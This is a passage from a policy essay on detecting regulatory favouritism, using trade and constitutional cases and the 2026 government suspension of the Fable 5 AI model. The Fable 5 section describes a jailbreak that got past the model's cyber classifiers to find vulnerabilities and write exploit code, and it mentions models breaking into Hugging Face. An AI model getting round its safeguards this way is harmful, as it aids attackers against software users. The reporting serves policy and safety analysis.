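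The conclusion also depends on the reader's initial belief. Someone who starts out 20 per cent confident that the regime is honest, perhaps because Dickinson's argument persuaded them, would rise to 67 per cent on seeing it license strong competitors, but only to 25 per cent on seeing it hold hearings. Two reasonable people can therefore disagree after seeing the same facts, though evidence with a high likelihood ratio will bring their views closer.

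Several weak signs can be added up only if they are independent, in the sense that a captured regime that meets one condition is no more likely than other captured regimes to meet the next. If a regime met five such conditions, each as informative as the hearings, confidence would rise from 50 to 81 per cent. The Civil Aeronautics Board's hearings, findings and court review came together, so an observer who had already counted the hearings would have learned little from the findings and court review.

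Captured regimes can also adapt, because once critics say they will judge a regime by its hearings, a regulator that wants to look honest will hold more of them. If captured regimes came to hold as many hearings as honest ones, hearings would no longer help tell the two apart, though they might still be useful to the people who attended.

The conditions most likely to stay informative are those that a captured regulator could meet only by giving up the benefits of capture. Publishing a longer explanation is a weak test because it takes captured and honest regulators the same staff time. Letting a capable rival into the market is a better test because an honest regulator gives up almost nothing by doing so, while a captured one must expose the firms it protects to competition. Which concession a captured regulator would resist depends on the kind of abuse, however. An official who is rewarding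 friends may gladly license a newcomer that a friend owns, but would find it much harder to give an enemy's company the same terms.

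## How do courts and trade tribunals detect disguised favouritism?

Trade tribunals and American courts have developed tests for whether a government's stated reason for a rule is believable, and whether officials had grounds for treating one party worse than another. Judges regularly decide these questions, though they seldom rule on whether an industry has captured a regulator. A challenger can often win without proving what the officials really wanted.

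### The opening clause of GATT Article XX

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which the World Trade Organization (WTO) administers, generally stops member countries from banning one another's goods. Article XX makes exceptions for measures that protect public morals, health or exhaustible natural resources, among other aims. A government could abuse these exceptions, for example by claiming a concern about pests in order to shelter its farmers from competition. The article, as reproduced in the WTO's *Analytical Index of the GATT*, therefore begins by forbidding governments to apply such measures in a way that amounts to "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination" between countries in the same situation, or that disguises a restriction on trade.

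A tribunal first checks that the measure serves one of the listed aims and then looks at how the government applies it. A measure with a good aim still fails if the government applies it unfairly. The United States lost the leading case, *US-Shrimp*, for this reason.

### US-Shrimp

Shrimp trawlers can trap sea turtles in their nets and drown them. The United States required its own trawlers to fit turtle excluder devices, which let turtles escape, in areas where they were likely to encounter turtles. Section 609 of a 1989 law also banned imports of shrimp from countries that the State Department had not certified. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand challenged the ban. In October 1998 the Appellate Body, which hears appeals from the WTO's panels, accepted that the ban served to conserve an exhaustible natural resource, but found three kinds of fault with how American officials had applied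 it.

The United States had given countries unequal terms. Fourteen countries in the wider Caribbean and western Atlantic had three years to adapt, while the four complainants had four months. American officials also made far greater efforts to share the excluder technology with the fourteen. They had negotiated a turtle convention with countries in the Americas but had not seriously tried to do so with the complainants, although section 609 required them to seek such agreements. The United States argued that later countries needed less time because excluder devices had improved. The Appellate Body rejected this argument because a government still has to write the rules, pay for enforcement and equip hundreds or thousands of boats.

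The ban also fitted its purpose badly. Officials certified only countries whose programmes were essentially the same as the American one, whatever the local conditions. They even turned away shrimp caught with an approved excluder device if the boat had fished in an uncertified country's waters, although the device had already protected the turtles. The Appellate Body concluded that the ban, as applied, was aimed more at getting other governments to adopt American rules than at protecting turtles.

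Finally, applicants had no hearing, no written decision with reasons and no appeal. A rejected country found out when its name did not appear on the published list. The Appellate Body objected that exporting countries could not be certain that officials were applying the rules fairly.

The Appellate Body did not find that the United States had lied about the turtles or meant to enrich American shrimpers. An American court had set the four-month deadline in a case brought by environmental groups. In Yandle's terms, these groups were the Baptists who got the ban extended, although the shrimpers, who already had to use turtle excluder devices, probably welcomed it. A government can therefore fail this test while acting in good faith, so failure is evidence of favouritism but not proof.

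### How the revised measure passed

The United States kept the statute and rewrote the guidelines in July 1999. Malaysia challenged the measure again, and in 2001 a WTO compliance panel examined each of the earlier faults.

| Fault found in 1998 | What the United States changed |
|---|---|
| Foreign programmes had to match the American one | Officials now accepted any programme of comparable effectiveness. Pakistan qualified with a mixture of excluder devices and trawling bans. |
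| Officials refused device-caught shrimp from uncertified countries | Officials admitted it, for example from Australia's northern prawn fishery. |
| Some countries got much more technical help | American experts offered training to any government that asked. |
| The United States negotiated seriously only in the Americas | It joined talks on a turtle agreement for the Indian Ocean and South-East Asia. |
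| Applicants had no hearing | Officials agreed to meet the applicant government after each inspection and, on request, after a preliminary assessment. |
| Applicants received no reasons | Officials had to explain a likely refusal in writing by 15 March, suggest remedies, and explain any final refusal by 1 May. |
| Applicants had no appeal | A rejected country could ask for reconsideration at any time or go to an American court. |

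The panel could not retroactively give Malaysia the three years that the Caribbean countries had to comply, so it considered whether the shorter deadline was still harming Malaysia. It found no evidence of harm, and Malaysia had never applied for certification.

Malaysia also argued that the United States should have concluded a treaty before imposing a ban. The WTO Appellate Body disagreed in October 2001, because that requirement would have let any country in the talks veto the measure by refusing to sign. The United States had to make comparable efforts to negotiate with each group of countries, but it did not have to reach agreement with all of them. The Appellate Body's approval also depended on the United States continuing those efforts.

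To decide whether the measure was a disguised restriction on trade, the panel then examined its "design, architecture and revealing structure", a phrase from an earlier case about Japanese alcohol taxes. American shrimpers had to meet comparable requirements, and they stood to gain little from the ban because the new guidelines had made it easier for foreign competitors to sell in the United States.

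This last finding is the best evidence of good faith in the case. A protectionist government could hold meetings and write letters and still refuse most applicants. It would be much less willing to admit competing shrimp from countries it had refused to certify, because it would lose the protection it wanted.

WTO review has weakened since then. The Congressional Research Service's *The World Trade Organization's (WTO's) Appellate Body* explains that the first Trump administration blocked new appointments until, in December 2019, the body had too few members to decide cases. A government that lost before a panel could then stall the ruling by filing an appeal that the body could not hear.

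### Reasons that fit the facts

American courts also consider how well a federal agency's decision fits its stated purpose. The Administrative Procedure Act lets them set aside a decision that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". In the standard example, the Department of Transportation decided in 1977 to require airbags or automatic seatbelts in new cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration withdrew the requirement in 1981, after Ronald Reagan became president. It had learned that carmakers planned to use automatic belts almost everywhere, and that passengers could detach most of them. If many passengers did so, the requirement would save few lives. Insurers, including State Farm, sued over the withdrawal.

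In *State Farm* (1983) the U.S. Supreme Court held that the agency had failed to connect the facts rationally to its decision. If detachable belts were the problem, the agency could have required airbags, but it had not considered doing so. It had also failed to explain why it did not require belts that passengers could not detach. And it had ignored the fact that a manual belt protects only people who remember to fasten it, whereas a detachable automatic belt works until somebody detaches it.

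The industry chose the weakest way to comply, and the agency used that choice as a reason to drop the rule, which is the pattern one would expect from corrosive capture. The justices did not have to decide whether the industry had influenced the agency, because the agency's explanation was inadequate either way. The ruling left the policy unsettled, and in 1984 the department restored a version of the requirement but promised to drop it if states with two-thirds of the population passed seatbelt laws.

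Pierce (2026) recalls that Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the four justices who dissented in part, argued that a change of administration can justify a fresh look at a rule's costs and benefits. His argument is a good reason not to treat every reversal as a favour to somebody. Bolinder (2026) adds that courts should leave even an unwise decision alone if the agency has explained it and linked it to the statute's purpose. But courts must first decide whether Congress gave the agency the power to act.

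The federal review of frontier models raises that prior question because Congress has passed no law establishing the review. A developer might still struggle to get a court to consider it. The Administrative Procedure Act generally allows challenges to an agency's final decisions, and an informal request to delay a release may not count as one.

### When the stated reason is untrue

A regulator can also give a good explanation that it doesn't believe. In 2018 Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross announced that the next census would ask people whether they were citizens. He said the Justice Department wanted the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. States and civil-rights groups sued, and internal documents showed that Ross had wanted the question since soon after he took office. His staff had looked for another department to request it, and officials at Homeland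 Security had declined before the Justice Department agreed.

In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court held that Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross could reasonably have chosen to add a citizenship question to the census, but that the reason he gave was contrived. The evidence did not match his explanation, and that was enough for the Court to rule against him without saying what the real reason was. The administration then abandoned the question.

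Challengers rarely get this far, because courts normally judge an agency on the documents it puts forward and look behind them only after a strong showing of bad faith. The justices also accepted that officials may have political reasons alongside the ones they state. If officials delayed an AI model both because they feared cyberattacks and because they disliked the company, an explanation that mentioned only cyberattacks would be incomplete but not contrived.

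### Singling out one firm

A company that suspects officials of holding a grudge against it can also bring an equal protection claim. When Grace Olech asked the village of Willowbrook, Illinois, to connect her home to the water supply, the village demanded a 33-foot strip of her land for access, though it had asked her neighbours for 15 feet. Olech believed that officials were punishing her for an earlier lawsuit. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), the Supreme Court let her claim proceed. It held that a single person can allege a violation of equal protection if officials intentionally treated them differently from others in a similar position without a rational basis. Olech did not have to prove ill will. Justice Stephen Breyer wanted to require something like ill will, so that ordinary planning mistakes would not become constitutional cases.

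Firms find this test hard to meet because no two frontier models are identical, so officials can usually point to some difference between them. In *Engquist v. Oregon Department of Agriculture* (2008), the Supreme Court also ruled out such claims by government employees. It reasoned that some decisions depend on individual judgement, as when a police officer stops one speeding driver out of many. The government could argue that reviewing an AI model is a similar decision. Mark (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, expects equal protection to be a minimal obstacle to AI licensing unless regulators single out one developer arbitrarily. He advises regulators to document each company's failures so that they can justify treating companies differently.

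Officials can also harm a disfavoured party by pressuring the companies it deals with. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the NRA, a gun-rights group, alleged that New York's insurance regulator, Maria Vullo, told executives at Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if the insurer stopped working with gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the alleged conduct, if true, violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Officials may criticise a group but may not coerce others into punishing its speech. Some of the insurance products did break New York law, but that would not excuse enforcing the law to suppress a viewpoint. Lower courts consider what the official said, what power the official held, whether the listener took the statement as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

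On this approach, an informal request can be coercive. In June 2026 OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 models to selected partners at the government's request, according to a statement that the Center for American Progress quotes. The government had used its export powers against Anthropic two weeks earlier, so OpenAI had reason to take the request seriously. But *Vullo* forbids pressure meant to suppress speech, and the officials seem to have been worried about cyberattacks. Anthropic's lawsuit over its designation as a supply-chain risk fits the doctrine better because it alleges retaliation for the company's views.

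### Is protecting established firms a legitimate aim?

All these tests assume that some purposes are improper. In the leading cases, which concern coffin sales, American courts disagree about whether protecting an industry from competition is an improper purpose.

Tennessee allowed only licensed funeral directors to sell caskets, and a licence required about two years of training. The Reverend Nathaniel Craigmiles wanted to sell caskets more cheaply than funeral homes, which typically marked them up by 250 to 600 per cent. The state argued that the rule protected public health and consumers. In *Craigmiles v. Giles* (2002), a federal appeals court found no sensible connection between the rule and those aims, because a licensed director could sell a leaky casket as easily as anyone else and Tennessee did not require people to use a casket at all. The court concluded that the rule served only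 to protect funeral directors from competition, which it held was not a legitimate aim.

Oklahoma had a similar law that required would-be sellers to complete an apprenticeship that included embalming 25 bodies. In *Powers v. Harris* (2004), another federal appeals court upheld it. The majority thought that states routinely hand out economic favours, and that protecting a local industry is legitimate unless it breaks a more specific rule of federal law. One judge rejected that reasoning but agreed with the result because he thought the law might help consumers. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

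If *Powers* is right, a court could be certain that a regulation exists to protect established firms and still have to uphold it. *Craigmiles* is only slightly more useful for detecting favouritism. Under both decisions, a judge asks whether any legitimate purpose could plausibly support an economic rule, even a purpose its drafters never had in mind. The Tennessee law in *Craigmiles* failed because the court found no such purpose. A rule about testing AI models for dangerous cyber capabilities would almost certainly survive this review even if established laboratories had lobbied for it and benefited from it, so survival is poor evidence of good faith.

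### Licences for speech

Courts are much stricter when officials decide in advance what people may publish. In 1962 Ronald Freedman showed a film in Baltimore without first submitting it to Maryland's board of censors. The state admitted that the board would have approved the film, but convicted him anyway. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) the Supreme Court overturned the conviction and set out safeguards for any such system:

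- The censor must bear the burden of proving that the film is unlawful.
- The censor must, within a short fixed period, either approve the film or go to court to stop it.
- The court must reach a final decision promptly.

Maryland's system had put the burden on the exhibitor, and in an earlier case a successful appeal over a film had taken six months. The justices also worried that a censor would be less responsive to free speech than a court. Carpenter's drug regulator has a comparable bias, since it suffers more for approving a bad product than for delaying a good one. The safeguards counter this bias by making delay a disadvantage to the official as well as the applicant. The Supreme Court had already held, in cases going back to 1938, that a licensing law needs clear standards, because an official with unlimited discretion can favour some speakers without admitting it.

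### Do the safeguards reach AI models?

This depends on whether releasing a model is speech. Coleman (2026) told legislators in Kentucky that the First Amendment protects people who build AI models as well as those who use them to speak or listen. *Freedom First*, by the libertarian group The Advocates, argues that licensing AI development would be a prior restraint, meaning a restriction that stops expression before it happens.

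Salib argues in the *Washington University Law Review* that AI models' outputs are not protected speech. Developers do not write the code a model learns in training, and nobody can interpret it, so nobody can specify or predict the model's outputs in much detail. On this view, those outputs don't express anything a human set out to communicate.

Mark treats the parts of a model separately. The training code that engineers write and discuss is probably protected. The trained parameters are closer to instructions for a machine, which courts have been less willing to protect. The outputs may count as the user's own speech, much as a painting is the painter's even if it doesn't turn out as intended. Listeners have rights too. In 1965 the Supreme Court protected Americans who wanted to receive foreign political propaganda, although the foreigners who wrote it had no American free-speech rights.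 This is a good reply to Salib, whose argument concerns the speaker.

Even if models are protected as speech, the government may not need to provide every procedural safeguard. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court excused a permit system for park events from the full *Freedman* procedure because the permits did not depend on what anyone would say there. Similarly, courts have often upheld restrictions on software because the government was concerned with what the code does. This reasoning applies well to a test of whether a model can break into a computer network, but less well to a test of whether it will explain how to make a biological weapon, because the regulator would then be judging the content of an answer.

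Mark recommends that policymakers assume the strictest position and build in clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court and a burden of proof on the government. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supervised his work, calls it a starting point in an area outside the institute's expertise. The advice is sensible even if courts never require these safeguards, because each one makes it harder for the government to hold up one company's model indefinitely without giving a reason.

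SpeechMap's *Algorithmic Prior Restraint* raises a problem that these doctrines don't cover. SpeechMap measures which topics AI models refuse to discuss, and it drafted the essay with help from Fable 5, the model it discusses. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July 2026, it had new cybersecurity filters that the Commerce Department had reviewed in private. It also had filters on biology and chemistry. The government might have asked for nothing on those subjects, been satisfied with the filters Anthropic already had, or made demands that those filters happened to meet. Users would see the same refusals in each case, so a writer who wanted to challenge them could not show that the government was responsible. The plaintiffs in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), who accused federal officials of pressing social-media companies to remove posts, faced a similar problem. The Supreme Court rejected their case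 because the companies had their own reasons for removing the posts.

### Fit, equal terms, reasons and review

Judges in these cases look for two kinds of mismatch that they can check. A measure may not fit its stated aim, as when the United States refused shrimp caught with an approved device. Or officials may treat people in the same position differently, as when they demanded 33 feet of land from one homeowner and 15 from another. Either check can miss an abuse that the other would catch. In *State Farm*, the agency had relaxed the rule for every carmaker, so comparing their treatment would not have exposed the problem. An official who applies a sensible rule only to an enemy would pass a test of fit.

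Reasons and review produce the evidence that the other tests need. Suppose two companies' models get the same score on the government's cyber test, but officials clear one in ten days and hold the other for thirty. The second company has a promising complaint, but it can make one only if it knows both scores and the reason for the delay. Reasons don't guarantee fair treatment, since the Civil Aeronautics Board gave them for decades without opening its market, but without them outsiders can't look for this kind of mismatch.

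### National security and the limits of proof

Courts apply all these tests more gently when a government invokes national security. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018) the Supreme Court upheld restrictions on travel from several mostly Muslim countries because the government had a plausible security reason, even though Trump had called for a ban on Muslims during his campaign. The government lost the census case a year later, when it had no comparable security claim. In 2025 the justices unanimously upheld a law that named TikTok and banned it in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it. They accepted that the app's size and foreign control justified singling it out.

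Congress has also exempted most American export controls from challenge under the Administrative Procedure Act, through the 2018 law that authorizes them. Officials used export controls in the Fable 5 case, where Anthropic had no published appeal procedure. Trade law has a separate security exception, Article XXI, which lets a government take action that it "considers necessary" for its essential security. In a 2019 dispute between Ukraine and Russia, a WTO panel held that a government must invoke the exception in good faith and that its measures must be at least plausible as protection of its security. The United States maintains that each country may judge for itself whether the exception applies.

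This deference is reasonable because judges know less than intelligence agencies about foreign threats, and publishing the evidence could help an attacker. But it also gives an official with a grudge a reason to call a decision a security matter. A security label is therefore weak evidence of good faith, especially if officials could have met the same threat while treating companies alike.

Litigation is also slow. *US-Shrimp* ended more than five years after the United States extended its ban to the complainants, and *State Farm* took nearly two years, whereas Fable 5 was offline for 19 days. A developer that wins in court after two years may have replaced the model several times by then, and it will have spent those years in a dispute with the officials who review its new models, so many companies would rather negotiate. A shortage of lawsuits could therefore mean that the regime is fair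 or that companies are afraid to challenge it.

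## Are public standards and a right of appeal signs of good faith?

Anthropic got its Fable 5 model back on sale in 2026 by negotiating privately with officials. The government had published no standard for restricting an AI model and no way to contest a restriction. Critics took this as a sign of abuse, but officials facing an emergency may not have time to write a procedure, so the lack of a standard or appeal doesn't by itself show bad faith.

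### The Fable 5 shutdown

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for using AI to find and repair flaws in important software. Fable 5 was for the public, and its safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that appear to seek help with a cyberattack.

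Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report. Amazon is a Glasswing partner and its cloud business sells access to Fable 5, so it stood to lose from a shutdown, and the report doesn't look like an attempt to sink a rival. But most of the public detail about the report comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in playing it down.

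At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a directive from the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security administers export controls. The directive barred foreign nationals from using either model, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, says in its lawsuit *Complaint* (2026) that Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the directive gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

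Officials described the same events as a last resort. One told Politico that they had acted "after begging them for hours to work with us", a remark repeated in the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an official also told Axios the administration had unsuccessfully asked Anthropic to pause the release. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. These accounts don't contradict Anthropic's. Officials could have pleaded for hours without putting anything in writing, which would have given Anthropic some warning but no evidence it could answer.

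On 26 June, after two weeks of talks, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, nineteen days after the shutdown. According to 9to5Mac, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed an export licence because it had agreed to detect and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for future releases and report any "malicious activity". Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations.

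Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time but interrupts harmless coding work more often. The company promised officials earlier access to its most advanced models, staff to work alongside government testers, and a large amount of computing power for government testing and research.

These terms don't obviously match the reason given to Axios. If the problem was that government systems weren't ready, officials may have finished hardening them by the end of June, or they may have decided that the new classifier made this less urgent. Lutnick's terms don't show which. The promises about future models also go well beyond repairing this one. They may be sensible, but officials obtained them while Anthropic's main product was off the market, and no published rule limited what officials could ask for.

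### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

Anthropic's main defence was that other models could already do what the Amazon researchers had made Fable 5 do. It reported that three less capable models found the same vulnerabilities: its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. It also reported that every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the single exploit. If that is right, barring foreigners from Fable 5 denied them very little.

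SecurityWeek reported that more than 100 security specialists, some from companies such as Adobe and Nvidia, asked the government that Sunday to lift the directive. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer, led the group, according to SC Media. Like Anthropic, they argued that Fable 5 was not uniquely dangerous. They know the field well, but those whose job is to defend networks also had reason to want the tool back.

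A more independent assessment had appeared the day before the shutdown. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 tests, most of which measure how well a model can exploit a flaw. It found that Mythos Preview, the version Glasswing partners received in April, was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* also found a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps.

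Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos was much better than earlier models at finding flaws. Reports of serious vulnerabilities at 21 organisations were 142 per cent above their 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, so older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, which is heavily audited software, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

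Epoch AI's review offers some support to both sides. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, and Epoch AI expected Mythos 5 to be modestly better than the Preview, so officials had good reason to worry about what Fable 5 could do without its safeguards. But the Amazon researchers had mostly shown that Fable 5 could find flaws, the skill in which the Mythos family's advantage is least clear.

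The government's best argument is that a small jailbreak can lead to a larger one. Officials who learned of the problem that week could not know how much further an attacker might get, which would justify a short suspension while somebody checked. This is a weaker reason for a nineteen-day suspension, because Anthropic said on the first evening that it had confirmed GPT-5.5 had the same level of capability, and government testers could probably have repeated that comparison within days.

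The officials' motives remain unclear. In March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation it usually reserves for foreign adversaries, while the Commerce Department kept an agreement with the company to test its models. Transformer concluded that it was hard to tell a safety decision from an attempt to crush a disliked company. If the officials had issued a written finding on the day of the decision, outsiders could have compared it with the evidence.

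### The framework that only some companies saw

Executive Order 14409 was supposed to replace improvisation with a regular process. The White House finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline. Two days later, an official acknowledged that the framework was unclassified but said this didn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (Axios, quoted by Protect Democracy). Officials then discussed it with selected companies. Gold (2026) reported in Semafor, in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, that these generally did not include smaller and open-source developers.

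On 9 September, 28 organisations wrote to Trump asking for the framework's release. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an AI policy group, led the letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology. The signatories included Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group, and Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group. The organisations accepted that the government might have legitimate reasons to withhold some parts, but insisted that it disclose the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operation.

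The coalition also argued that a framework shared only with the largest companies could "enable regulatory capture". This could happen without any lobbying. A company that knows what reviewers will look at can run the right tests and prepare the paperwork while it is still training a model, whereas other companies have to guess and may lose weeks if they guess wrong. The size of this advantage is unknown, and a seven-page document may contain little that a competent developer couldn't work out. Officials could still remove the advantage with little effort by sending the document to everyone.

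Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Marcus (2026) reported in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that by mid-September the government had released 132 pages of records, which revealed very little. The two sides then reached an agreement about the request. The government still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

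Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the letter and index that the government sent on 30 October. The 30 records come to 60 pages. One is the framework, dated 31 July. Another 28 are messages to AI laboratories naming the trusted partners that officials had cleared to use a model early. Protect Democracy had also asked what legal authority the framework rests on, and the government identified one record, a draft executive order from May, and withheld that too. The framework was still unpublished in early November, and Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's reasons for withholding it.

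The government relied partly on Exemption 1, which protects only properly classified information. That seems to conflict with what the official said in August. The official may have been mistaken, or somebody may have classified the framework later, as the law sometimes allows. If the government classified it only after Protect Democracy's request, the classification is weaker evidence of a real security concern than if officials had classified the document when they wrote it.

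### What has to stay secret

Security is a serious reason to withhold part of the framework. The Next Web points out that sophisticated adversaries can learn from a published review what officials check and what they don't. If officials published their exact tests, a developer could train its model to pass them, and an attacker could look for dangerous skills that the tests leave out.

These risks come from the contents of the tests. Knowing how long a review lasts or which office hears an objection doesn't help anyone break into a hospital's computers. Protect Democracy asked for the procedure, the participants and the criteria for access, but not for the classified benchmarks and thresholds. In August the Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand (2026) released a letter from senators asking the administration to explain its policy in an unclassified response, with a classified annex if necessary.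 The same division between public and classified material would work for the framework.

Even fairly technical security information can be published. On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page report on how its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face the month before, including why its safeguards had failed. The comparison is limited, because a company can describe a weakness after fixing it, whereas the government needs to keep using its tests.

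The hardest question is whether to publish the threshold. Protect Democracy was content to leave it secret. The Atlantic Council wants the criteria that expose a company to restriction to be public, because "a standard no one can see is one no company can plan around". But developers could train a model to score just below a published threshold. A reasonable compromise would be to describe in words what makes a model too dangerous, keep the numerical cut-off classified, and show each developer its own result.

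| Part of the framework | Who should see it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Steps, deadlines and responsible officials | Everyone | They are of almost no use to an attacker |
| Description of what justifies a restriction | Everyone | Companies need it to plan, and courts need it to judge a decision |
| A model's score and the cut-off | The developer under review, in confidence | It can't contest a result it hasn't seen |
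| Test questions and methods | Cleared reviewers | Developers could train models to pass |
| Flaws that testers find in other people's software | The software's maker, then everyone after the repair | Attackers could use them in the meantime |

Anthropic has proposed public criteria of this kind for jailbreaks, scoring each one on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easily others could discover it. On Anthropic's account, the Amazon jailbreak would score low on the first two. It might score higher on the others, because Anthropic also described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, which sounds easy to use and discover. With public criteria, officials could have disagreed with Anthropic about how to weigh these scores, and outsiders could have followed the disagreement.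 But Anthropic is drafting the criteria with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, so somebody independent would have to check that the companies weren't setting a standard to suit themselves.

### What a usable appeal contains

An appeal helps only if the company can find out what to contest, take its case to someone who might disagree with the first official, and win in time for the result to matter. This requires a written finding, notice, an independent decision-maker, a deadline, interim relief, publication, and standing for people besides the developer.

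In the finding, officials should name the dangerous capability, summarise the evidence and explain why a narrower measure wouldn't be enough. This also commits them to a reason. In the Fable 5 case, officials could move from hardening government systems to demanding promises about future models without having to explain the connection.

Notice means time to respond before an order takes effect. In an emergency, a company may get only a few hours, or officials may have to act first and hear from it afterwards. But Anthropic had ninety minutes on a Friday evening, which was too short to separate foreign users from American ones, so an order about foreigners led to a shutdown for everyone. Transformer suspects that officials knew this would happen. If they had been required to hear from Anthropic first, they would have had to confront the problem before acting, and nobody would have to guess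 whether they foresaw it.

The person who hears the appeal should be named in advance and should not have made the original decision. Independence has become harder to arrange since *Trump v. Slaughter*, in June 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the president may dismiss the heads of agencies Congress had meant to be independent, except the Federal Reserve. thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5* quotes the policy writer Dean Ball, who noted that CAISI, the government's model-testing body, was under a stop-work order for most of the Fable 5 affair. Anthropic says CAISI researchers did test its old and new safeguards and judged both extraordinarily strong. A reviewer inside the government could still correct a technical mistake, but one whom the president can dismiss is unlikely to overrule a decision based on the president's grudge. The last appeal therefore needs to go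 to a court. Congress would have to allow such appeals, because it has exempted most export controls from the usual legal challenges.

A restriction should lapse if the reviewer hasn't upheld it by a set deadline. Interim relief is a temporary arrangement that limits the damage during an appeal. For example, a reviewer could have let Fable 5 stay available but ordered Anthropic to send all requests to examine code for flaws to a weaker model. Programmers would have lost some useful help for a week or two, but everyone else could have kept using the model. Interim relief can also favour the government. If a jailbreak really did expose powerful attack skills, the reviewer could leave the suspension in place until the hearing.

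Publishing a decision lets other companies learn from it. The Bureau of Industry and Security often explains its restrictions in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, but it settled the Fable 5 terms privately. Another developer that finds a similar jailbreak cannot know whether a new classifier will be enough, or whether it should also offer the government computing power.

A developer will appeal when officials are too strict but not when they are too lenient, so if only developers have standing to challenge a decision, appeals can't expose regulation that industry has weakened. Nor would they help customers who lose a service, or software makers who are refused early access and, like the exporters in *US-Shrimp*, find only that their names aren't on a list. But companies could use a broad right of appeal to delay a competitor's release. One answer is to let rivals demand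 the same terms or challenge a lenient decision, without suspending the release during the review.

### The Fable 5 case under the Atlantic Council's rules

The Atlantic Council, a foreign-policy think tank, has proposed several of these safeguards. The Commerce Department would publish criteria stating which capabilities trigger a review, how serious a problem must be, how much notice a company gets and how it can appeal. CAISI would evaluate models, and the Bureau of Industry and Security could restrict a model only on the basis of a written CAISI finding. The government would need a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm" to issue an emergency order against a product already in public use. Congress's commerce and intelligence committees would receive that finding within 48 hours, and the order would expire after 30 days unless officials produced new evidence.

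Under these rules the Bureau could not have acted on 12 June until CAISI had put its finding in writing. On the public evidence, CAISI would have struggled to find broad and ongoing harm, since Anthropic said it had received no report of a jailbreak that led to a harmful result. Fable 5 would probably have stayed online. The Atlantic Council, however, says the restriction might still have happened.

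This exposes a weakness in the proposal. If officials can act only against ongoing harm, they have to wait until attackers have started. If the Amazon technique had unlocked everything Mythos 5 could do, it would have been foolish to wait until attackers had ruined a hospital network. A better test would also let officials act against serious harm that is likely to happen before an ordinary review could finish, and require them to explain why they expect it.

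If CAISI had made the finding, the committees would have received it by the evening of Sunday 14 June, the day the security specialists published their letter. Legislators could have compared the government's evidence with the objections to it. But they could not have put Fable 5 back online, and those from the president's party might have been reluctant to embarrass the administration. Notice to Congress makes it harder for the government to act without any evidence, but it does not replace a right of appeal.

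The 30-day limit would have expired on 12 July. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, so the limit alone would not have shortened the shutdown. But it could have strengthened Anthropic's position in the negotiations, because by late June the company could have refused further demands and waited less than two weeks for the order to lapse. An appeal with a seven-day deadline would have done more, because it would have produced a decision by 19 June, 12 days before the model came back. The Atlantic Council calls for an appeal process but doesn't specify a deadline or say who would hear the case.

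It does describe a problem that any such procedure would have to manage. If what companies tell CAISI can lead to enforcement, they may stop sharing information, and people who find jailbreaks may stop reporting them. Amazon's researchers found a weakness in a product that Amazon sells, and as a result nobody could buy it for nineteen days. A company in Amazon's position might search less hard next time. Published criteria would help with this too, because a researcher who finds a minor jailbreak could be fairly confident that reporting it won't take a product off the market.

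### Is informal control worse than a licence?

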